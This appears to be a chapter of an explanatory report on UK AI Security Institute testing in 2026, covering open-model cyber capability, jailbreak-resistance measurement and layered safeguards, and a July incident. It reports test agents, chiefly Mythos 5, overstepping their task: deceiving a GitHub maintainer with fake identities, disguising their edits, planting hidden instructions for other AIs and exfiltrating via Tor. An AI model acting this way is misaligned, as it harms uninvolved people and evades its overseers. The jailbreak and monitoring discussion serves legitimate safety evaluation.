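A second open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, fits the estimate of four to seven months less well. On the short challenges, it matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. But on The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models for cyber tasks even when it was new. DeepSeek's model was therefore more than seven months behind on that test, so the estimate describes the best open model better than open models in general.

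The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lead of closed models appeared to have shrunk. It cautioned that the result did not show whether open models would soon match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, because the open models in the comparison were only catching up with closed models from before those jumps. The institute may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it had made no special effort to bring out their full ability.

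On 16 October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated the cyber gap at six to seven months. This is at the upper end of the institute's July range, so the two estimates broadly agree. The difference is too small to show that the gap had widened, especially as new models were released in the three months between the estimates. Both groups also measured how far behind open models had been, which is an uncertain guide to when the next one will catch up.

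If a gap of four to seven months persisted, an open model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could appear between about January and April 2027. This range counts from September 2026, when the institute already had Astra. The forecast is uncertain, but defenders would be unwise to plan for a later date for that reason alone.

Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got around its refusals.

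### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The NCSC responded to Zero Energy on the day the institute published its results. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), it also advised IT teams to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

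This advice treats the range result as a warning about what attackers may soon be able to do. The attacks already under way were less sophisticated. A week earlier, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were running AI agents with software designed for security testing, often together with cheap open models. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left less room for error at organisations that had neglected basic protections.

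There is less evidence on the total amount of harm. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. He pointed to the growing number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, including more than a thousand in one month in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of such flaws. The later report of more AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily contradict this, because attackers may have been using AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

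Faster updates make sense in either case, since they close known flaws before an agent can use them. Reducing what an organisation exposes to the internet is also sensible, but Zero Energy offers little evidence of how much this would help against the Astra models, because the configuration error let them reach internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. The institute will be able to measure the outer defences better when it runs the next version from outside the network.

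## How safeguards are tested

In a safeguard test, testers assume the model is able to give harmful help, leave its protections on, and try to find out whether a determined person can still get that help. In its cyber-range tests, by contrast, the institute disabled OpenAI's filters for hacking requests "to measure underlying capability", as OpenAI put it.

A model can be very capable and still poorly protected against misuse. UK AISI used results from a public competition to compare models' general ability with their resistance to attack, and found that differences in ability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort its developer puts into them.

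### The layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives one of the fullest descriptions of how these safeguards work together.

The innermost layer, the model's trained refusals, stops people who simply ask for harmful help. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most serious biological prompts.

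Filters outside the model are meant to catch harmful answers that the model fails to refuse. At OpenAI, a fast classifier first flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In those conversations, a second, more thorough model checks whether the response breaks the company's rules and can block it. OpenAI's larger models also have a monitor on their internal activity that can pause an answer partway through.

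OpenAI monitors accounts over longer periods for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as repeated attempts to get prohibited help. It can then restrict or ban an account.

Developers use more than one layer of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. On a set of deliberately difficult cases, OpenAI's filters caught 94.8% of the harmful biological material and missed 5.2%. If refusals miss 5.7% of dangerous requests and the two layers fail independently, a rough calculation gives only about 0.3% getting through both. OpenAI trains the layers separately to make them less likely to fail together. But attackers look for requests that get past both, so the true figure against a skilled attacker could be much higher.

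Attackers can also try again. OpenAI's filters caught 80.6% of the difficult cyber cases. At that rate, someone who made five independent attempts would have a 66% chance of getting at least one past the filters. Account monitoring matters here because each blocked attempt can add to the evidence against the account.

A test result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the ordinary version completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing working demonstrations of software flaws, while a version for vetted defenders completed 92%. Google also gave vetted defenders a separate version of Gemini 4 Argon, so a strong result for the public version would not show what happens if a criminal takes over a trusted account.

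### How the institute measures strength

Members of the institute's "red team" act as attackers. "We try really hard to get the answers out," its leader, Xander Davies, said in the New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Above all, the team looks for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many different prohibited requests. Someone planning a serious crime would need answers to many questions, so a universal jailbreak would be far more useful to them than a trick that works once.

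UK AISI records how much expert time it takes to find a way past a model's safeguards. This gives an estimate of the effort an attack takes, but it usually rests on a single search by one team. A more experienced team might need less time, and so might the same team when testing a company whose defences it already knows. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its specialists.

Testers then check how widely the attack works by trying it on a set of prohibited requests. The result depends on which requests are in the set. The company being tested often supplies these requests based on its own definition of misuse, so the test can miss harms that the company's rules don't cover.

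Testers also measure how much of the model's ability remains under an attack, since an attack is of little use if it makes the model give poor answers. OpenAI published an example from its testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model normally solved 83.6% of a set of cyber tasks. Under the best automated attack OpenAI had found, with the filters prevented from blocking anything, it solved 83.0%, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the filters working, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and after OpenAI made repairs it succeeded on none.

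Models attacked with the jailbreaks that the institute had found by December 2025 gave prohibited information about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards. However, the institute's timings measure how long it takes to make a model comply. UK AISI cautions that compliance alone does not show that the answers are correct or that a beginner could use them, which is what the ability tests assess.

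Safeguards also hinder legitimate users when they block harmless requests, and a model that refused everything would pass any safeguard test. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but it handled 94.3% of the most serious prompts safely, down from 95.8%. GPT-6 Astra handled 99.8% of the serious prompts safely, but its score on harmless ones fell to 97.8%.

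### The institute's results from 2025 to 2026

By December 2025 the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. Its published timings begin with two unnamed models from different points in 2024 and 2025. The later results come from OpenAI's system cards:

| Published | Model | Type of misuse | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
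| December 2025 | Unnamed earlier model | Biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Unnamed model released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | Often within hours |

The first two rows show a roughly fortyfold increase in effort. The red team used an already public weakness against the earlier model but had to develop a new attack for the later one. UK AISI attributed the increase to extra layers of protection and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

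This progress was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given that month, Davies (2025) put the time needed at five hours for biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. Some recent systems still failed against basic attacks that anyone could look up, and some answered malicious requests without any attack.

The main change since then is that strong protection has spread to cybersecurity, at least at OpenAI. The institute needed six hours to get past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, close to the time the best biological safeguards required in 2025. The comparison is loose because the models and requests differed. The attack worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns.

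GPT-5.6 doesn't show a clear further improvement. OpenAI wrote that its cyber safeguards for Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and appeared to preserve its ability. The institute's testers had help that real attackers would not have, including OpenAI's exact rules and immediate information about what the filters had detected, so the hours they took don't measure how long a criminal would need.

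Expert time may also become a less useful measure as attacks become automated. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a computer does most of the searching, the attacker's budget matters more than how many hours an expert has available.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to break.

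FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol looks much better than the institute's, but the institute had more inside information, and OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported before releasing the model. Both results are consistent with a product that is hard to attack from outside but still has weaknesses a well-informed team can find. Google's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is poor, but it doesn't establish how well the company protects Gemini 4, which came out later.

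OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference, because OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that it had designed its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models. When OpenAI searched for new attacks, it found more jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws, and it then worked to block those jailbreaks.

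### One case from finding to repair

Google's account of outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro includes no example of a problem being fixed. OpenAI has described one such case in detail, from its work with the institute on biological safeguards between May and August 2025.

The tests covered the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and began before OpenAI released either product. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations. OpenAI switched off account bans for the testers so that its enforcement system would not keep interrupting their work.

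The two teams met about once a week. Over the summer the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the fault, OpenAI made engineering changes to the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or gave further training to classifiers that had missed something. It also used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitors were improving.

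Testing the complete product was particularly useful. The institute found configuration faults that let harmful material pass without triggering moderation. These faults were outside the model, so testing the model alone would have missed them.

The institute then attacked the strengthened version, and the cycle repeated. By the end, its testers could still find universal attacks, but they needed sophisticated methods and triggered many warnings. With account bans switched on, an outsider doing the same would probably have lost access before finishing. OpenAI reported that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger, but it published no before-and-after timings, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was.

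Later work did not always include the final retest. After the institute found a universal attack that broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in 2026, OpenAI made several updates and gave the institute a new version to check. A configuration problem in that version prevented the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak from its separate tests with other outside experts, but those tests did not replace a retest by the institute.

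The institute and OpenAI returned to repeated rounds of testing with GPT-5.6. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak by launch, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones. Blocking one jailbreak may leave many related ones open, so a fix needs testing against new attacks as well as the original. Jailbreaks differ in this way from many ordinary software faults, such as the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI closed within one business day.

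### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

Tests by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, show that this progress was limited for ordinary users of the main chatbots. In spring 2026, GAO tried to obtain attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Artificial Intelligence*, which GAO released on 18 November, reports that the attempts succeeded with all four.

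Two of the services produced information for a mass-casualty attack with an improvised explosive device. The other two produced information for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours and included targets, locations and timing. GAO identified the services only as A to D in its results, so readers can't match a plan to a company.

Depending on the service, the safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round them with common methods. GAO then checked the attack plans through research, surveillance of the sites and interviews with experts. It judged the plans feasible, although Mascaro (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked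 high walls that would have hidden the targets.

It is harder to judge how much the chatbots added. GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but argued that the danger lay in combining it within hours instead of weeks or months. That speed could still considerably help someone who already had weapons and intended to use them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all given models to the institute by then. GAO's finding does not mean the institute had missed these weaknesses. Its published safeguard results concentrate on biology and cybersecurity, where companies have also put their strongest filters. OpenAI's two-stage filter for GPT-5.6, for example, covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, so it probably would not cover a plan to shoot at an electrical substation. Even in the areas it examines, the institute had reported universal jailbreaks in every system, and it can't make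 a company wait until they are fixed.

The finding shows that "tested by the government" is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is safe in general. The public needs to know which harms the testers examined, how hard the safeguards were to break, and whether anyone checked that the fixes worked.

None of the companies' replies, as Mascaro reported them, addressed the findings in much detail. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content from an AI system. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

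In its reply, Google said that GAO had tested earlier models and that Google continued to improve them. GAO did test earlier models, since Gemini 4 came out months after the tests. But the institute's comparison of ability and resistance shows that a newer model is not automatically better protected. Google could support its reply by letting outsiders repeat the tests on Gemini 4 and publish the results.

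### Models that anyone can download

The filters and account monitoring around ChatGPT or Gemini work because the company runs the model on its own computers. Someone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can leave out these safeguards, so only the protections built into the model remain.

Trained refusals are a weak safeguard for open-weight models, since UK AISI found that people can remove them cheaply with basic techniques. Davies estimated that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If testers discover a new weakness in an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model faces the same problem if its weights are stolen.

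One possible protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that leaving the material out reduced the targeted ability while leaving others largely intact. But the protection did not necessarily last when someone trained the model further.

Strong safeguards on hosted models can still create what UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. This period may be short, because the best open models are about four to seven months behind hosted models on the institute's cyber tests. A hosted model with weak safeguards could end this period on the day it is released.

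## How the tests themselves are kept safe

An agent that can break into a simulated network may also be able to attack a real one, so testers have to contain it while they measure its abilities. In July 2026 the institute failed to contain agents in one of its cyber tests, and over about three days they used their internet access to target real people and organisations that had no part in the test. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months while it changed how it ran them.

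### The July incident

The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges and asked the agents to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the task, and AISI counted 19 separate actions:

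| Model | Runs | Runs in which an agent overstepped | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would overstep elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The other five models never overstepped, but this is only mildly reassuring because they averaged about nine runs each. A model that oversteps in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of completing nine without overstepping.

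A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long attempt to get malicious code into a public open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

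The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it qualified this in its technical report with "to the best of our knowledge" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A maintainer recognised the malicious code and rejected it, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. The people involved still had to deal with a deception created by someone else's test. AISI acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had prevented a worse outcome.

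On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The response was fast, but the agents had been overstepping since 25 July, so the institute's main weakness was slow detection. Detection might have taken even longer if the agent had not happened to use Tor.

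The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users they had contacted. It published its report on 4 August, a week after the alert. It also began searching records of its past tests, which contained nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Why the agents had internet access

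A human attacker can download tools, read documentation and look up known flaws online. If testers deny an agent the same resources, it may fail because it lacks a tool, and they will underestimate how much it could help a criminal. But internet access also lets the agent reach real systems. AISI had judged that risk acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It had a recent reason to reconsider, because on 21 July, four days before the trouble began, it had reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

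AISI could probably have kept much of the realism without an open internet connection. It said it had granted internet access so that agents could download the tools they needed, but it could have supplied many of those from a local copy or a short list of approved sites. Many security tools are on GitHub, which the agent used for its attack, so testers would have to let an agent download from the site without letting it post there.

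Later results suggest that strong models can complete at least some tests without the internet. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy without a connection, though it might have been faster with one. Testers would need something closer to the real web, such as a simulation of it, to measure how well an agent researches a target online.

Internet access made the attacks possible, but it only partly explains why the agents attempted them. In some runs, the institute had misconfigured the prompt, which made the task wrongly appear impossible to solve within the agent's scope. Other agents exceeded their scope even with the correct instructions. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the technical report, the institute also listed as a factor that no one had "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do online. The institute explained that such instructions had not previously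 seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

In August the institute could not say whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. To investigate, Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about the test's scope. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. These findings weaken the excuse that the agent simply mistook real people for part of an exercise.

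Unfounded statements in a model's reasoning that its targets are simulated also make agents harder to supervise, because someone who reads them may let the run continue. A monitor therefore needs to check independently which systems and people an agent is contacting.

### The pause and the three changes

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reported that several of the institute's teams had worked on its security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. The institute had promised three changes before it resumed its highest-risk evaluations, and it had now made them:

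- It tightened controls on internet access. The institute already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the cyber ranges had been the exception. Its August plan was to make staff justify internet access each time, where previously they had granted it by default.
- It introduced monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block an action outside the task. In July, by contrast, staff had reviewed the agents' activity only after the general alarm.
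- It reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. Designers should now assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and should limit in advance what it could do. They also check that an agent can solve the task by the intended route.

Of these changes, the network controls probably protect people best, because they can stop an agent from reaching outsiders even if the monitor misses something. Checks on the design are less dependable, as the configuration error in Zero Energy showed. That mistake distorted the test but didn't endanger anyone else, because the internet was off.

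In a follow-up on 23 October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends that testers use passwords and keys that expire quickly and practise their emergency shutdown. A drill would help the institute, whose one-hour response in July depended on staff being available on a weekday morning.

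AISI described the work it had completed by 1 October as a first phase. It could resume "most evaluation activity", which implies that some tests were still on hold eleven days before Narayan announced that the newest models were under evaluation. By 10 November AISI was running Zero Energy with OpenAI's cyber filters off, so at least some of its most demanding cyber tests had restarted. AISI had also planned an independent review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, but in August they were still deciding what it would cover.

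The institute continued some testing during the pause, and examined OpenAI's Astra in September. But the pause came at a bad time, because OpenAI and Anthropic launched several major new models that month. The institute could not run the cyber tests it considered most dangerous, which are also the most likely to reveal a serious new ability.

### Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI disclosed a security incident on 21 July, and Anthropic disclosed three on 30 July, while the institute was still investigating its own. In December Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report, said both companies' agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Someone had connected Anthropic's agents to the internet by mistake, so the Reuters wording could wrongly suggest that they broke through a barrier.

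Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traced its cases to evaluations built by a single outside partner. The testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it online. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company it was meant to attack, so it found and compromised a real website with the same name, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, treating this as part of the simulation.

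The institute had opened the connection on purpose and set no explicit limits on its use, while Anthropic's agents had a connection they weren't supposed to have and had been wrongly told that nothing was real. In both cases the testers had switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, and nothing else kept the agents from reaching outside systems. The Anthropic cases also show why a better prompt would help little. An agent that believes its surroundings are simulated has less reason to be careful, and testers can be wrong about what they have connected it to.

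Anthropic took much longer than the institute to find some of its incidents. The institute noticed its own in three days, while Anthropic's earliest went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records, but its automated search missed a set from tests that had also been online. In August, staff gathering material for METR found those records, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious. Because Anthropic's first search missed an incident, a clean result from the institute's review of its old tests would not rule out others.

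The incidents are unlikely to have been a stunt to show off the developers' new models, though Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected this. Anthropic's agents got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which do little to show what an advanced model can do. The institute also had to admit mistakes and suspend work central to its purpose.

### Protecting unreleased models and findings

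Companies that lend the institute an unreleased model have to trust it to protect the model and contain it. Developers usually provide access through an interface, so the model's weights most likely stay on the company's computers. A thief who broke into the institute would then not get a copy. But someone with stolen login details could use a version with its safeguards off until the company noticed and cut the connection.

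The institute also holds material that would be valuable even without the model. Records of cyber tests may contain working attacks, reports to developers describe ways past their safeguards, and companies share internal documents such as OpenAI's guidance on biological misuse. AISI's August report mentions no theft of a model or leak of a company's confidential data. But it deals mainly with what the agents did to outsiders, so it offers little evidence of how well the institute protects such material from theft.

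Outside suppliers add to the risk. Martindale (2026), writing for Tom's Hardware, reported that unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model after a chain of breaches in third-party tools. The institute was not involved, but it also relies on other organisations and, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, had partnered with 22 of them within months of its launch. Many may never handle an unreleased model, but any that do need protections as strong as the institute's own.

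The institute had been testing its platform before the July incident. In March AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment that separates them from other systems. In early July it described using frontier models to look for configuration errors on its own research platform. This work addressed a different danger from the July incident, in which the agents already had a route to the outside world and so did not try to break out of their sandbox or attack the institute's systems.

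In an April trial, the institute placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide clues about where it was running. The agent still identified the institute and an operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent with internet access could post such information publicly, just as one of the July agents posted messages for other agents on GitHub. Tighter network controls therefore protect the companies' secrets as well as the public.

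The institute also limits what it publishes about its most dangerous tasks and about unreleased models. It has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to study how the rules for reporting software flaws could apply to weaknesses in AI safeguards. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker first and allow time for a fix before they publish. This works less well for jailbreaks, which are harder to fix.

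The institute showed poor judgement about containment, but it was candid about the incident. Country News wrote that the report highlighted "the lax state of safeguards" around agent testing. That criticism is fair, because the test gave powerful agents an open connection and had no dedicated monitor. The institute depends on voluntary access, so it had an obvious reason to play the incident down, but within a week it published a report that named the models and listed its own errors.

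The companies' later conduct is better evidence of trust than their statements. Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute on the investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). It then launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing and without saying why, but in October it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside the institute's own analysis. OpenAI gave the institute Astra about a month after the report and an unreleased successor in November, with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI, at least, evidently still considered the institute safe enough to test its strongest models.

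People outside the companies have less say. The GitHub maintainer had no agreement with the institute and no way to refuse the risk, and The Record noted that the summer's incidents raised questions about liability and standards of disclosure. METR's review could help if it covers the institute's handling of login details and company documents as well as the agents' behaviour, and METR publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether the new controls work. Anthropic's agreement with METR is a useful model because it gives the reviewers an initial eight weeks, records from beyond the period of the incidents, and access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

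## Who acts on the results

When the institute finds a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, only the developer can repair the model or hold it back. The institute can report its findings but can't make anyone act on them. Ministers and MPs spent much of autumn 2026 arguing about whether to change that.

### Where a finding goes

The developer usually gets the results first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2024. The company then decides whether to fix a weakness, tighten limits on who can use the model, or do nothing. It can also disagree with the testers and release the model anyway. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ".

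Ministers and security agencies also act on the results. UK AISI says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* noted in 2025 that UK AISI had partnered with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, so defence officials probably see some of its work.

Government bodies can act on a finding without the developer's help if the action concerns Britain's own defences. The National Cyber Security Centre's advice on the day of the Zero Energy results is the clearest public example of a test result leading quickly to official action. The advice was for possible victims of an attack and did not require OpenAI to do anything.

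The US government has a weaker claim to British test results, because the 2024 memorandum does not override a developer's confidentiality terms. It is still the most powerful recipient, because it can restrict who uses an American system, as it did in June with export controls on two Anthropic models. No public evidence shows that a British finding prompted those controls.

The public sees the least of the results. AISI says that because its work is sensitive, it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". Developers also remove material. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, complained in Parliament on 30 November that Anthropic had "redacted a lot of the evidence" in an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He did not name the evaluator. Byrne posted a transcript of the exchange that evening in *Today's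 AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed report on an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. But the institute could disclose, without describing any method of attack, that it had tested a model, which risks it had covered and whether serious problems remained at launch. It has published none of this for Gemini 4 Argon. It is also unclear whether a developer can veto publication or only ask the institute to leave out confidential details.

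### Findings that changed a product

The institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which cites the science department's annual report. On its own, this government count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed.

OpenAI's account of its work with the institute in summer 2025 is the most detailed public description of test findings leading to repairs. Anthropic published a shorter account that September, describing a universal jailbreak that British and US government testers had found. The jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges so that the company's filters missed them. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

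In both cases, the evidence that testing led to the changes comes from the company. Its engineers are in the best position to know why they changed something, but the company benefits from saying that its product has improved and its testers are satisfied. Google's claim that outside tests informed its decision on Gemini 3 Pro is even weaker, because Google gives no example.

None of these accounts describes a company delaying or cancelling a launch because of the institute. The tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place close enough to its release to raise the question of whether they affected the launch. The institute supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating, so the two agreed about the danger, but that doesn't show that the institute's tests changed the rating or the terms of the launch.

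There is no public case of the institute delaying a release, so the argument that voluntary testing can hold back a dangerous model has no documented British example to support it. Delays may still have happened, because a company could move a date after a bad result and neither side would have much reason to announce it.

### What the institute can compel

The institute has no power to require a company to supply a model, switch off its safeguards, fix a fault, delay a launch or publish a result. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it depends on developers' goodwill. The business committee also said that the institute "is not a regulator".

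The institute has had this problem almost since it began. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 a different Commons committee found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The MPs asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. That was about the strongest penalty available, because a company that refused had broken a promise it made at Bletchley, but not the law.

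As of September 2026, the UK government could press Anthropic to cooperate with the AI Security Institute, but it had no testing law to enforce. After the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter in the Commons with the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

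*An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that members of the House of Lords were asking for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch" to shut down dangerous systems. Such a power would be used once a system was already causing trouble. It would also be of limited use against a model that runs on computers abroad or that people have already downloaded.

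### The October measures and the cyber bill

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. The defensive measures he announced that day, including possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would help Britain withstand a failure but would not give the institute a right to see a model.

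The bill mainly covers organisations that attackers might target. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Those covered would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or risk larger fines, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

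In October the government said it would "explore" strengthening the bill and the wider regime against AI risks, including autonomous systems escaping human oversight. It also promised to look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office left the details for later talks with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures.

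A reporting duty that fell only on essential services would probably not have required anyone to report the institute's own July incident, in which a GitHub maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. The incident was a near miss by any ordinary definition, but it didn't involve a hospital or power company. To require reports of such cases, the rule would also have to cover developers and testers.

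Narayan called on companies not to release systems they can't control, to listen when their scientists warn of serious dangers, and to investigate unexpected behaviour. He added that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". His requests created no new legal duties, and each company decides for itself whether it controls the risks adequately.

A week later the government went further, though accounts differ on how far. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and stop them happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and a consultation with industry were to follow. The government also proposed sharing information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence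 alliance, which includes the United States.

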